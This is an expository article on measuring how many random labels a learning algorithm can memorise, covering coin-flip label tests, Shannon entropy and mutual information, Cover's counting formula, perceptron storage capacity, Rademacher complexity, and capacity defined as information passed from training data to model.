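# Measuring how many random labels a learning algorithm can memorise

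## What it means for a classifier to store labels

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, to one of a fixed set of classes. In supervised learning, a computer builds the rule from a training set of inputs that already have labels. The learning algorithm is the whole procedure that turns the training set into a classifier. For a neural network, it includes the network's design, the optimiser that adjusts its numerical parameters, any regularisation (a constraint or penalty that favours simpler rules) and the decision about when to stop. People train classifiers to label unlabelled inputs, but a learning algorithm can also score well on the training set just by storing its labels. The amount it can store and reproduce is its memorisation capacity. Researchers estimate this capacity by training on random labels, which are drawn independently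 of the inputs.

### Ten coin flips

Suppose we label ten photographs by flipping a fair coin for each one, with heads for class A and tails for class B. We train a classifier on the labelled photographs, run it on the same ten, and find that nine of its answers match the coin flips.

With ordinary labels, a score of nine out of ten would be hard to interpret. Sandoval Segura, Lauw and colleagues (2019), in *The Labeling Distribution Matrix (LDM)*, describe performance in supervised learning as a mixture of memorisation, generalisation and luck. Memorisation is the retrieval of a stored label, generalisation is the use of a pattern that links inputs to labels and holds outside the training set, and luck is a correct guess. A classifier that labels nine out of ten pictures of cats and dogs correctly might have stored nine labels, or it might rely on the shape of the ears and have stored none.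 Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give an example from language models, which generate text instead of choosing a class. If a model trains on a text that contains the value of 2 to the power of 100 and later produces the correct 31-digit number, it may have stored the digits or it may be able to do the arithmetic.

When coin flips decide the labels, a classifier cannot generalise from them, because nothing in a photograph affects how the coin lands. A rule that fits the first ten flips has an even chance of being wrong about the eleventh. Rong, Khant and colleagues, in *The Label Recorder Method*, rely on this when they train and test a classifier on the same randomly labelled data, so any correct answer must come from storage or luck. Experiments on neural networks support this reasoning. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image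 classification*, gave random labels to the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained 20 networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, their accuracy stayed near chance, and they disagreed with one another while becoming more confident.

Suppose a classifier is trained on ten inputs labelled by coin flips and then gets nine of the labels right. If it guessed all ten, it would get nine or more right only about once in 93 attempts, so pure guessing is a poor explanation of the result. But it could have stored some labels and guessed the rest. A classifier that had stored either eight or nine labels would score exactly nine half the time. With seven stored labels the chance is three in eight, and with six it is one in four. A single run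 on ten inputs therefore shows that the classifier stored a good many labels, but gives little information about how many. Larger training sets and repeated runs with fresh coin flips narrow the range.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Counting labels works well enough when every label is a coin flip, but less well for comparing datasets with different numbers of classes, because a label chosen from ten classes takes more space to store than one chosen from two. The usual common unit is the bit. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper by Shannon that founded information theory, explains the bit using switches. A switch with two stable positions stores one bit, and N switches have 2^N possible states, so they store N bits.

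If ten coin flips assign one of two classes to each of ten examples, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible labelings, and recording which one occurred takes ten bits. Shannon gave the example of a desk calculator's digit wheel, which has ten positions and so holds log2(10), or about 3.32 bits. A label drawn uniformly from ten classes carries the same amount of information. Random labels for all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 therefore carry about 166,000 bits.

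These figures assume that all the options are equally likely. Entropy, written H, extends the measure to options with unequal probabilities p1, p2 and so on:

H = −(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + ...)

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. For a given number of classes, entropy is highest when the classes are equally likely. This is a good reason to draw random labels uniformly, because each label then carries as much information as possible. With uniform labels, a classifier also gains little on a large dataset by always predicting the most common label.

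Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Morris and colleagues write it as

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains in X, on average, for someone who knows Y. Let X be the ten coin-flip labels and Y the trained classifier. Someone who wants to reconstruct the flips and has not seen the classifier lacks ten bits. If the classifier turns out to be a table that holds eight of the labels, that person now lacks two, so the table carries eight bits about the labels. If training ignored the labels altogether, the person still lacks all ten. The mutual information is then zero, even though the classifier's answers will match about five of the flips.

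Shannon used a noisy communication line to show why the number of correct symbols is a poor measure of information. The line carries 1,000 random binary symbols a second, and noise corrupts one in every hundred. It transmits information at 919 bits a second, which is less than the 990 symbols that arrive correctly, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong and telling the receiver would take another 81 bits a second. If the noise is so heavy that the received symbols are unrelated to the transmitted ones, half of them still match, but the line carries no information. Shannon remarked that one could do equally well by flipping a coin at the receiving end. A classifier's score on random labels needs the same kind of correction to convert it to a number of bits.

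### The rote memoriser

Rong and colleagues use a deliberately simple learning algorithm as a reference point. Their rote memoriser is a lookup table with room for a fixed number of labels. It returns the stored label for any example in the table and guesses uniformly at random for everything else. Suppose it trains on d examples with random binary labels and stores m of them. It gets all m of those right and, on average, half of the other d − m. Its expected accuracy is therefore

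(m + (d − m)/2) / d = 0.5 + 0.5m/d.

With k equally likely classes a guess succeeds once in k attempts, and the formula becomes 1/k + (1 − 1/k)m/d. Both versions assume that the training set is at least as large as the table. A smaller set fits entirely, and accuracy is 100%. For a table with room for 100 labels, the formulas give these figures:

| Training examples | Expected accuracy, two classes | Expected accuracy, ten classes |
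|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 75% | 55% |
| 500 | 60% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 19% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 12% |

The formula can also be solved for the size of the matching table, which is m = d(2A − 1) when the observed accuracy on d binary labels is A. For each wrong guess there is on average one correct guess, which looks the same as a stored label, so nine correct answers out of ten correspond to eight stored labels and one lucky guess. Guesses succeed less often with ten classes, so 90% accuracy corresponds to storing about 89% of the labels instead of 80%.

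The memoriser's accuracy drops sharply once the training set outgrows its table, but Rong and colleagues found that the accuracy of most standard methods declines more gradually. They attribute this to interactions between the labels that methods such as decision trees and logistic regression store. Adjusting the classifier to get one example right often changes its answer on others.

The work of storing one entry in a lookup table does not depend on how many other entries there are, but in one experiment neural networks learned each random label faster when there were more of them. Attri and Guth counted how many times a network had to process each randomly labelled image before it reached 95% training accuracy. Their fitted curve falls from just under 60 presentations per image, with a sixteenth of CIFAR-10, to about 36 with the whole training set. The effect also appeared when they replaced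 the photographs with random pixels, so shared features of natural photographs cannot be the whole explanation. They did not identify a mechanism. The statement that a network "stores 8,000 labels" is therefore best read as a comparison with a lookup table of 8,000 entries, which would get the same score.

### Errors on new data

The generalisation gap is a classifier's true error minus its training error. The training error, also called the empirical error, is measured on the training set, and the true error is the expected error on fresh examples from the same source (*Generalization in Classification*, in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*). By the standard observational definition, an algorithm overfits when its true error is higher than its training error (Bashir, Montañez and colleagues, 2020, *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Overfitting and Underfitting*).

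In the coin-flip example, the training error is 10% and the expected error on new photographs, labelled by new flips, is 50%, so the gap is 40 percentage points. In general, a rote memoriser whose table holds m of d random binary labels has a training error of 0.5 − 0.5m/d and an error of 0.5 on new data. The gap is 0.5m/d, half the fraction of labels stored, so on random labels measuring the gap is nearly the same as measuring the amount stored.

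That link does not hold when the labels follow a real pattern. In the cats and dogs example, a lookup table that holds eight of the ten labels still gets 10% of the training photographs and 50% of new ones wrong, because it stores real labels the same way as random ones. A classifier that relies on the shape of the ears might get 10% wrong on both. A test on random labels measures how much an algorithm can store when there is nothing else to learn, not how much it does store when there is a real pattern to find. Some neural networks that can fit random labels perfectly also do well on new data when the labels are real.

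### What a model could store and what training stores

A neural network with a fixed layout can represent an enormous number of classifiers, one for each setting of its parameters, though some settings give the same classifier. The set of all these classifiers is the hypothesis class. The learning algorithm picks one classifier from this class, and there may be many that it would never pick on any training set.

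Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, turn this into two kinds of capacity. Representational capacity is the set of hypotheses that a model can express with some value of its parameters. Effective capacity is the set that a particular learning algorithm can reach by training on some dataset:

EC(A) = { h : there is a dataset D for which A can produce h }.

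Here A covers the training procedure as well as the model. Arpit and colleagues give the example of a named network trained for 100 epochs (full passes through the data) with a stated optimiser and step size. Changing the number of epochs gives a different A, possibly with a different effective capacity, although the hypothesis class is the same. They define both capacities as sets. To turn these sets into amounts of storage, we can ask how much label information the best classifier in the hypothesis class could hold, and how much the classifier found by training does hold.

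The difference between what a network can represent and what it memorises in training can be large. In one experiment, Attri and Guth trained a network of fixed size to memorise labels for images made of random pixels. When they kept the batch size (the number of examples behind each parameter update) and the learning rate constant, the network needed fewer epochs (passes through the data) to memorise larger training sets. When they increased both settings along with the size of the training set, the network failed to memorise a quarter of CIFAR-10, or any larger share, within 100 epochs, although its representational capacity was unchanged.

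A test on random labels directly measures effective capacity, because it only examines classifiers that training found, though Sandoval Segura and colleagues, and later Rong and colleagues, present such tests as a way to assess representational capacity. Success shows, after allowing for luck, that the hypothesis class contains a classifier that can store that many labels. Failure is much weaker evidence that no such classifier exists, since a better optimiser or a longer run might have found one.

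The question is how many labels or bits a given learning algorithm can store on given data, and what that number implies about its errors on new data. In 2019, Sandoval Segura and colleagues knew of no general method for measuring this capacity in an arbitrary algorithm. They wanted to measure it because it limits how much of a good score memorisation can explain. Suppose an algorithm can store at most 100 labels and gets 900 of 1,000 real binary labels right, with the two classes equally common. Storage accounts for at most 100 of the correct answers, and guessing on the other 900 examples would add about 450. Only a real pattern in the data can explain the remaining 350 or so. If the algorithm could store all 1,000 labels, memorisation could explain every correct answer, so the training score alone could not show that it had learned any pattern.

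## Counting the labelings a set of classifiers can produce

Mathematicians can calculate the representational capacity of linear classifiers exactly, without training any. A linear classifier multiplies each number that describes an input by a weight, adds up the results, and assigns the input to class A if the total is positive and class B if it is negative. On a fixed set of inputs, each setting of the weights gives one labeling, and many settings can give the same labeling. The classifier can reproduce labels chosen by coin flips only if they match one of these labelings, so the number of labelings limits how much it could store.

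### Cover's formula

With N weights, each input is a point in N-dimensional space, and the classifier separates the two classes with a flat boundary through the origin. When N is 2, the boundary is a line. If no two of P points lie on the same line through the origin, rotating the boundary through a full turn moves it across each point twice. Each crossing changes one label, so the rotation produces 2P labelings. For three points, that is 6 of the 8 possible labelings.

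Thomas Cover set out the formula for any number of dimensions in a 1964 report for the US Air Force, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, and published it in 1965. He credited several earlier authors with proofs, most of which were variants of an argument by Ludwig Schläfli. The formula holds for points in general position, which means that every group of N or fewer points is linearly independent. Random points from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, satisfy this condition with probability 1.

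The derivation adds one point at a time, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short version. Let C(P, N) be the number of labelings of P points. Take any one of them and add a new point. If some boundary that produces this labeling passes exactly through the new point, a tiny tilt puts the point on either side, so the old labeling extends to two new ones. If no such boundary passes through the new point, they all leave it on the same side, and the old labeling extends to only one. The total therefore grows by the number of labelings that a boundary through the new point can produce. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so this number is the same as for P points in N − 1 dimensions:

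C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1).

A single point has two labelings in any number of dimensions. Pascal's triangle follows the same rule of addition, and the solution is a sum of its entries, the binomial coefficients:

C(P, N) = 2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + ... + (P−1 choose N−1)].

For N = 2 this gives 2P, as the rotating line did. There is also a convenient way to read the formula in terms of coins. Since P points have 2^P labelings in all, the share that a linear classifier can produce equals the probability of getting at most N − 1 heads in P − 1 fair coin flips. Here are the results for ten weights:

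| Inputs (P) | Labelings that ten weights can produce | Share of all labelings | log2 of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% | 10 |
| 11 | 2,046 | 99.9% | 11.0 |
| 15 | 29,826 | 91% | 14.9 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 50% | 19 |
| 30 | about 33 million | 3% | 25.0 |
| 100 | about 3.8 trillion | 3 × 10^−18 | 41.8 |
| 1,000 | about 5 × 10^21 | 2^−928 | 72.2 |

*Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) includes a proof that no arrangement of the points allows more labelings than the formula gives, and *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that points outside general position allow fewer. For example, if all the inputs to a ten-weight classifier lie in a five-dimensional subspace, it can produce no more labelings than a classifier with five weights. Finding the exact number of labelings for such data is harder, according to *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional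 Data Structures* (2026).

The formula also applies to some classifiers with curved boundaries. Cover showed that it holds for any rule that takes a weighted sum of N fixed functions of the input. A quadratic curve in the plane has six weights, for 1, x, y, x², xy and y², so it can produce C(P, 6) labelings of P points as long as no six of them lie on one such curve. An adjustable offset, which lets a flat boundary miss the origin, counts as one more weight.

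### VC dimension, storage threshold and growth function

The table contains three different measures of capacity. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which a hypothesis class can produce every binary labeling. For a linear classifier with ten weights it is 10 rather than 11, because the classifier cannot produce two of the 2,048 labelings of eleven points in general position.

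The storage threshold is the number of inputs at which the classifier can produce half of all labelings. For ten weights it is 20, because 19 coin flips are as likely to give at most nine heads as at least ten. For N weights it is 2N, or two labels per weight. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) defines capacity this way and justifies choosing one half by noting that the share of labelings the classifier can produce drops sharply when N is large. With 1,000 weights, that share falls from about 99% at 1,900 inputs to about 1.5% at 2,100, whereas with ten weights it falls only from 59% at 19 inputs to 41% at 21.

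Cover described the same threshold as a waiting time. Suppose we add randomly labelled points one by one until no linear classifier fits them all. The number of points fitted before the failure has the same distribution as the number of coin flips needed to get N heads, where N is the number of weights. Its mean is 2N and its standard deviation is the square root of 2N, so a linear classifier with 1,000 weights can typically fit 2,000 random labels, give or take 45.

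The growth function is the largest number of labelings that a hypothesis class can produce on P inputs. For linear classifiers it equals C(P, N), and its logarithm, measured in bits, has no upper limit as P grows. With ten weights, the logarithm is 19 bits for 20 inputs, 72 bits for 1,000 and 162 bits for a million. For large P, each doubling of the number of inputs adds about N − 1 bits. The growth continues indefinitely because the weights are real numbers with unlimited precision, and each extra input can distinguish settings of the weights that previously gave identical answers.

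Someone who already has the 1,000 inputs needs 72 bits to write down the classifier's answers on all of them, so 72 bits is also the most information those answers can give about the original labels. This does not mean that ten weights can store any 72 labels. For 72 random labels, the chance that some setting of the weights fits them all is about one in 27 billion.

For other hypothesis classes, the growth function is often hard to calculate, but the VC dimension limits it. The Sauer–Shelah bound, which Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published independently in 1972, applies to any class with VC dimension v. On any P inputs, such a class can produce at most

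(P choose 0) + (P choose 1) + ... + (P choose v)

labelings. For v = 10 and P = 1,000 this allows about 2^78, compared with the 2^72 that a linear classifier achieves. Once P exceeds v, the number of labelings can grow only as a polynomial in P, while the number of conceivable labelings doubles with every input. The bound also ties the storage threshold to the VC dimension. At P = 2v + 1 it equals exactly half of all labelings, so no hypothesis class has a storage threshold above 2v + 1. Linear classifiers, at 2v, come within one label of this maximum.

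### Gardner's calculation and binary weights

In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner studied the same problem by measuring weight settings instead of counting labelings as Cover had. She fixed the inputs and a random labeling, and asked what fraction of all weight settings reproduces the labels. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes no answers, so the settings can be pictured as points on a sphere. Each labelled input rules out half of the sphere. Gardner estimated the typical size of the remaining region with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered materials. The region shrinks to nothing at two labels per weight. Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, point out that Gardner's result agrees with Cover's and extends it to more complicated data, such as correlated inputs.

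One such extension requires each input to be on the correct side of the boundary by at least a margin κ, measured in units of the typical size of the weighted total. The capacity in labels per weight is then

1 / E[max(κ + Z, 0)²],

where Z is a standard normal variable and E denotes the average. With no margin this gives 2, and with κ = 1 it gives about 0.52.

Mathematicians later made the calculation rigorous for margins of zero or more. *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* (2019) credits a proof to Shcherbina and Tirozzi, and *Algorithmic pure states for the negative spherical perceptron* (2020) lists three proofs by different techniques. The 2020 paper also explains that training is easy in this case because finding suitable weights reduces to a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve whenever the region of solutions has some volume. A good learning algorithm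 for a linear classifier can therefore store about as many labels as the hypothesis class allows.

If each of a classifier's N weights must be +1 or −1, there are only 2^N settings, so the classifier can hold at most N bits, or one label per weight. Gardner and Bernard Derrida applied the simplest form of the replica method and got 4/π, or about 1.27 labels per weight, which is impossible because it exceeds that limit. Krauth and Mézard used a more elaborate form and predicted 0.83, the point at which the typical number of working settings falls to about one. As a rough check, they calculated the point at which Gardner's surviving region should contain only one of the 2^N allowed settings, and got 0.85.

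The average number of settings that fit P random labels is a misleading guide to capacity. *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) explains that rare draws with very many fitting settings dominate this average, and that the typical number is exponentially smaller. The average would suggest a capacity of 1, because each random label rules out half of the settings. On average 2^(N−P) settings therefore survive P labels, and this number stays above one until P reaches N.

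The prediction took 37 years to prove. Early work by Kim and Roche and by Talagrand showed only that the capacity lies strictly between 0 and 1. In *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018), Ding and Sun proved that the capacity is at least the predicted value, provided that a certain function of one variable has its maximum where numerical plots suggest. Huang proved the matching upper bound, subject to a similar condition on a function of two variables. In July 2026, *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* proved both conditions with computer assistance, which completed the argument and placed the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600 labels per weight. The proof covers the case without a margin, for inputs made of independent Gaussian numbers, random signs and many other kinds of random numbers. In *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (2025),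 Nakajima showed that the same threshold applies to a classifier that gives several yes-or-no answers at once, each with its own N weights.

Real-valued weights of unlimited precision thus store only about 2.4 times as many random labels as weights of one bit each. However, Gong and Li (2026) proved in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* that almost every setting of binary weights that gets all the labels right is isolated, meaning that the nearest other such setting differs from it in at least a fixed fraction of the weights. A training algorithm that flips a few weights at a time therefore cannot move from one typical solution to another without passing through settings that get some labels wrong.

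### Rademacher complexity

The measures so far describe perfect recall, but a classifier that fits 90% of its random labels has also stored a good deal. Rademacher complexity takes partial success into account. Write the two classes as +1 and −1, draw a random label σ for each of P fixed inputs, and let h(x) be the answer of classifier h on input x. The Rademacher complexity of the hypothesis class on these inputs is

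R = E[ max over h of (σ1h(x1) + σ2h(x2) + ... + σPh(xP)) / P ],

where E is the average over all draws of the labels. Each product is +1 when the classifier's answer matches the label and −1 when it does not. For a classifier with accuracy A, the expression after the maximum is therefore A − (1 − A) = 2A − 1. The classifier that maximises it is also the most accurate one, so the best average accuracy on random binary labels is (1 + R)/2. (Some textbooks use 0 and 1 for the classifier's answers, which halves R.)

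We can check this on the three points in the plane. The best classifier gets every label right for the six labelings that the class can produce, and two out of three right for the other two. The average accuracy is therefore (6 × 1 + 2 × 2/3)/8 = 11/12. The best correlation is 1 in six cases and 1/3 in two, so R = 5/6, and (1 + 5/6)/2 is also 11/12. A class with only one classifier has R = 0 and an accuracy of 50%, and a class that can produce every labeling has R = 1. For binary labels, R is also the fraction of the labels that a rote memoriser would have to store to get the same score.

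The growth function also limits R. By a standard inequality for the largest of a finite number of random sums, R is at most the square root of 2 ln(C)/P, where C is the number of labelings the class can produce. For linear classifiers with ten weights and 1,000 inputs, this bound is about 0.32, so the best one averages at most about 66% accuracy on random labels. A lookup table would need up to 316 entries to match that accuracy, although the classifier's answers carry at most 72 bits.

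Measuring R exactly would require finding the best classifier in the class for every draw of the labels. A trained model from the class cannot be more accurate than the best classifier, so the average of 2A − 1 over training runs is a lower estimate of R. If an optimiser stops at 80% on random labels, R is probably at least about 0.6, but it could be 1. The result of a single run also depends on which labels were drawn, though this matters less on large datasets. For 1,000 inputs, the best achievable accuracy varies between draws with a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points. Averaging over repeated draws reduces the effect of this variation, but it does not correct the underestimate caused by a weak optimiser.

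Perfect accuracy on random labels is more informative, but people can still infer too much from it. In *A Capacity Scaling Law for Artificial Neural Networks*, Friedland and Krell (2018) infer that networks that fitted random labels perfectly in experiments have a VC dimension larger than the size of the dataset. However, a linear classifier with ten weights can fit 91% of all labelings of 15 points, although its VC dimension is only 10. If a class can produce at least half of the binary labelings of n inputs, the Sauer–Shelah bound guarantees a VC dimension of at least (n − 1)/2, but no stronger bound follows without further assumptions.

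Researchers introduced the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity mainly to bound the generalisation gap. Both describe the hypothesis class, not the learning algorithm.

### How many parameters a network needs

Neural networks with several layers have no equally simple formula, but some exact results exist. *Counting Function Theorem for Multi-Layer Networks* extends Cover's count to networks of units that each output one of two values. For some arrangements of the inputs, which occur with nonzero probability when the inputs are drawn at random, the number of labelings has the same form as Cover's, and the capacity is again two labels per weight. Other arrangements may allow more labelings.

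Most theoretical work since then has been on ReLU networks, whose units output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) summarise the progress in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*. Early constructions used roughly n parameters to memorise n labels. Park and colleagues reduced this to about n^(2/3), and Vardi and colleagues to about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. No construction can do much better for every dataset, because the VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most about its number of parameters times its number of layers. A network cannot have more layers than parameters, so W parameters give a VC dimension of at most about W². The saving depends on depth, and a network with ten layers would still need about n/10 parameters. The version by Yu and colleagues has about √n layers, with only six units in each.

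These constructions assume that the inputs are not too close together. A network that has to memorise any dataset of n inputs, whatever their positions, needs about n parameters. Friedland and Krell argue that a network's capacity grows at most in proportion to its number of weights, however precise the weights are. The square-root constructions exceed this limit for typical random inputs that are a reasonable distance apart. The disagreement arises partly because Friedland and Krell's definition of capacity requires success on every dataset whose inputs are in what they call random position, with no minimum distance between inputs. Part of their proof also looks doubtful. They argue that only the sign of each weight in a linear classifier matters for storage, but then weights of +1 and −1 would store as many labels as real-valued weights do.

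The assumed precision of the parameters matters even more in practice. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) measures precision as the number of bits needed to represent one parameter, a definition from Vardi and colleagues. Multiplying this by the number of parameters gives the size of the model in bits. Since n random binary labels contain n bits, a model that can reproduce any labeling must have at least n bits. A construction with about √n parameters would use about 1,000 of them for a million labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so each parameter would need about 1,000 bits. Practical networks usually store a parameter in 32 bits or fewer. At 16 bits, a million labels require at least 62,500 parameters, whatever the network's design.

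Similar results hold for transformers, the networks behind current language models. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* proves that about √n parameters are enough to memorise one next token for each of n sequences, and that this is optimal up to logarithmic factors. As before, these parameters need far more precision than real ones have. In the setting of *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), storing n facts requires only on the order of (log n)² parameters outside the embeddings, which are the learned lists of numbers that represent individual tokens. If the facts are random and the precision is ordinary, the embeddings must store nearly all the information, because the other parameters are too few to hold it.

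Memorising labels that follow a real pattern can take far fewer parameters. Yu and colleagues proved that, for some data distributions, a fixed number of parameters can memorise a sample of any size. This requires inputs from different classes to stay at least a fixed distance apart. Coin-flip labels violate the condition once the sample is large enough, because some inputs with opposite labels are then closer together than that distance.

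## Capacity as information passed from data to model

In 2020, Bashir and colleagues proposed defining a learning algorithm's capacity as the largest amount of information, in bits, that a trained model can carry about its training set. Under this definition, two algorithms with the same hypothesis class can have very different capacities. For example, one might pick the classifier that best fits the training set, while the other returns the same classifier every time.

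### The communication channel

Let D be a random training set and let G be the model that algorithm A produces from it. The capacity of A is

C(A) = max over data distributions of I(G; D).

Shannon used the same formula for the capacity of a communication channel. Here the training set is the transmitted message, training is the channel, and the model is the received signal. A noisy channel can turn the same transmitted symbol into different received symbols, each with some probability. Similarly, a learning algorithm can produce different models from the same dataset, each with some probability, because training often involves random choices such as the starting parameters.

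The amount of information passed to the model depends on the data distribution. For example, an algorithm that assigns the most common of eleven binary training labels to every input can produce only two models, so G carries at most 1 bit. Labels from a fair coin reach this limit because they make the two models equally likely. If each label instead has a 90% chance of being A, B is the most common label in only about 3 training sets out of 10,000, and the model carries about 0.004 bits. Bashir and colleagues call the amount for one fixed distribution the distributional capacity. The algorithm's capacity is the maximum over all distributions, which is 1 bit in this example.

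Other researchers have used definitions of the same form. Alabdulmohsin (2014), in *A Mathematical Theory of Learning*, had already modelled a "learning capacity" on Shannon's channel capacity. It measures dependence between the data and the model as a distance between two probability distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1 rather than in bits. Morris and colleagues define the capacity of a language model as the maximum of their own measure of memorisation over data distributions. In practice, they train on datasets of different sizes and look for the point at which the amount memorised stops rising. Algorithms that keep all their data never reach such a point, so their capacity means little without a stated number of training examples.

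Bashir and colleagues also define capacity at a given point in training and for a single dataset. Time-indexed capacity applies the main formula to the model after i steps. Pointwise information transfer compares the probability of getting model g from dataset d with its probability when the dataset is unknown:

C(g, d) = log2 [ p(g | d) / p(g) ].

Averaged over all datasets and the models they lead to, this gives the distributional capacity.

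Sehra, Flores and Montañez (2021), in *Undecidability of Underfitting in Learning Algorithms*, construct a case that illustrates both variants. They use it to prove that no program can decide, for every algorithm and dataset, whether the algorithm will always underfit. The training set is a single example. Suppose it has four binary features and a binary label, all chosen by coin flips, so there are 32 possible datasets. At the first step, the algorithm outputs a model that answers 0 for every input. This model has probability 1 whatever the dataset is, so the transfer is log2(1/1) = 0 bits. At the second step, the algorithm outputs a model that gives the correct label for the training input and the opposite label for the other 15 possible inputs. Each dataset now leads to a different model. The model has probability 1 given the dataset and 1/32 without it, so the transfer is log2(32) = 5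 bits, which is all the information in the dataset.

### Variation between datasets and variation between runs

The two entropies in the formula for mutual information give a more practical way to think about capacity. Suppose that the set of possible models is finite, as it is on any computer that stores numbers with limited precision. Let P_d be the distribution of models that the algorithm produces from dataset d. If we do not know the dataset, the probability of getting model g is the average of these distributions:

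p(g) = sum over d of p(d) P_d(g).

Call this average distribution P̄. The uncertainty about G before anyone sees the dataset is H(G) = H(P̄). For someone who knows that the dataset is d, the remaining uncertainty is H(P_d), and its average over datasets is H(G | D). Subtracting that average from H(P̄) gives

I(G; D) = H(P̄) − E[H(P_D)].

The first term measures how much the output varies when both the dataset and the random choices in training change. The second measures how much it varies between repeated runs on the same dataset. We subtract the second because that variation contains no information about the data.

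An algorithm that picks one of 1,024 models at random has a first term of 10 bits, but its second term is also 10 bits, so its capacity is zero. The majority-vote algorithm has no randomness, so its second term is zero. If we make it output the wrong class 10% of the time, the first term is still 1 bit for fair coin flips, but the second rises to 0.47 bits, so only 0.53 bits pass from the data to the model.

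Neural networks usually vary a lot between training runs because different random starting parameters lead to different final parameters. Varied output is therefore weak evidence of high capacity unless we know how much of the variation comes from the data. Sandoval Segura and colleagues had a related problem with their labeling distribution matrix, a table of predicted probabilities after training on different datasets, because a high score could come from either varied predictions or unconfident ones.

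The decomposition also gives a simple upper limit. With |G| possible models, H(P̄) is at most log2 |G|, so capacity is too. Ramalingam, Espinosa Dice and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Generalization Error Through Bias and Capacity*, restate a refinement from the 2020 paper:

I(G; D) ≤ log2 |G| − 2b² − E[H(P_D)].

Here b is the algorithm's bias towards a chosen set of models, which is the probability that its output falls in that set minus the probability that a uniformly random model does. A strong bias should reduce capacity, because the algorithm responds less to the data. But b cannot exceed 1, so the refinement never lowers the limit by more than 2 bits. For an algorithm that always returns the same one of 2^100 models, the refined limit is about 98 bits, although the true capacity is zero.

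### Information about inputs and information about labels

A training set consists of inputs X and labels Y, and a model can carry information about both. The chain rule for mutual information separates them:

I(G; D) = I(G; X) + I(G; Y | X).

The first part is what someone can learn from the model about which inputs were in the training set. The second is what someone who already has the inputs can learn from it about the labels. In the single-example case of Sehra and colleagues, the first part is 4 bits, because anyone can identify the training input by trying all 16 possible inputs and finding the one for which the model's output differs. The label accounts for the remaining bit.

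A test on random labels can provide evidence only about the second part, because the person running it supplies the inputs and checks the answers. With n binary labels, this part is at most n bits, but the first part can be far larger. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 photograph takes up 24,576 bits, and its label carries 3.32 bits. Labels therefore make up about one bit in 7,400 of an uncompressed copy of the dataset. Compression would shrink the photographs, but most of the information in the copy would still be about the inputs.

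### Stored and recalled

An algorithm can also store a label and fail to reproduce it. For example, k-nearest neighbours keeps the whole training set and classifies an input by a vote among the k closest stored examples, so a stored label can be outvoted. If the model G includes the stored examples, it determines D completely, so I(G; D) equals the entropy of the dataset, the highest value possible, whatever the value of k. Alabdulmohsin uses the term "lazy learner" for an algorithm that returns its training set as its model.

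The number of neighbours, k, makes a large difference to how many shuffled labels a k-nearest-neighbour classifier recalls. Rong and colleagues shuffled the labels of 300 images of handwritten zeros and ones, 150 of each. The shuffled labels carry about 296 bits, slightly less than 300 because shuffling keeps the two classes equal in size. With k = 1, each training image is its own nearest neighbour, so the method recalls every label. Accuracy falls to 65% with k = 6 and 59% with k = 21.

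These scores can be calculated by counting votes. With k = 21, an image contributes one correct vote for its own label, and its 20 neighbours vote at random. The prediction is correct if at least ten of those neighbours have the same label as the image, which has a probability of 58.8%. Rong and colleagues did this calculation for k = 6, where ties are possible, and got 65.6%. A rote memoriser would need to store only 54 labels to score 59% on the 300 images. But k-nearest neighbours stores all 300 labels, and setting k to 1 recovers them without retraining.

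In general, a classifier's answers on the training inputs cannot contain more information about the labels than the model does, since they are computed from the model and the inputs:

I(answers; Y | X) ≤ I(G; Y | X) ≤ I(G; D).

This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which holds that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A recall test therefore gives a lower limit on what a model stores. The model may store much more than the test shows, as it does here, so a low score may mean that the algorithm stores little or that it uses little of what it stores. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of the information in the answers. A classifier that swapped the two classes would get every label wrong, but anyone who knew about the swap could recover all of them.

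### Overfitting as a mismatch

Bashir and colleagues use capacity to define overfitting without referring to errors on new data. They define the complexity of a dataset as the length of the shorter of two descriptions. One is the shortest program that gives the correct label for every input, plus a description of the machine that runs it. The other is an uncompressed list of all the inputs and labels. An algorithm overfits when its distributional capacity exceeds the average complexity of the datasets. It underfits at a given step when its time-indexed capacity is below that average.

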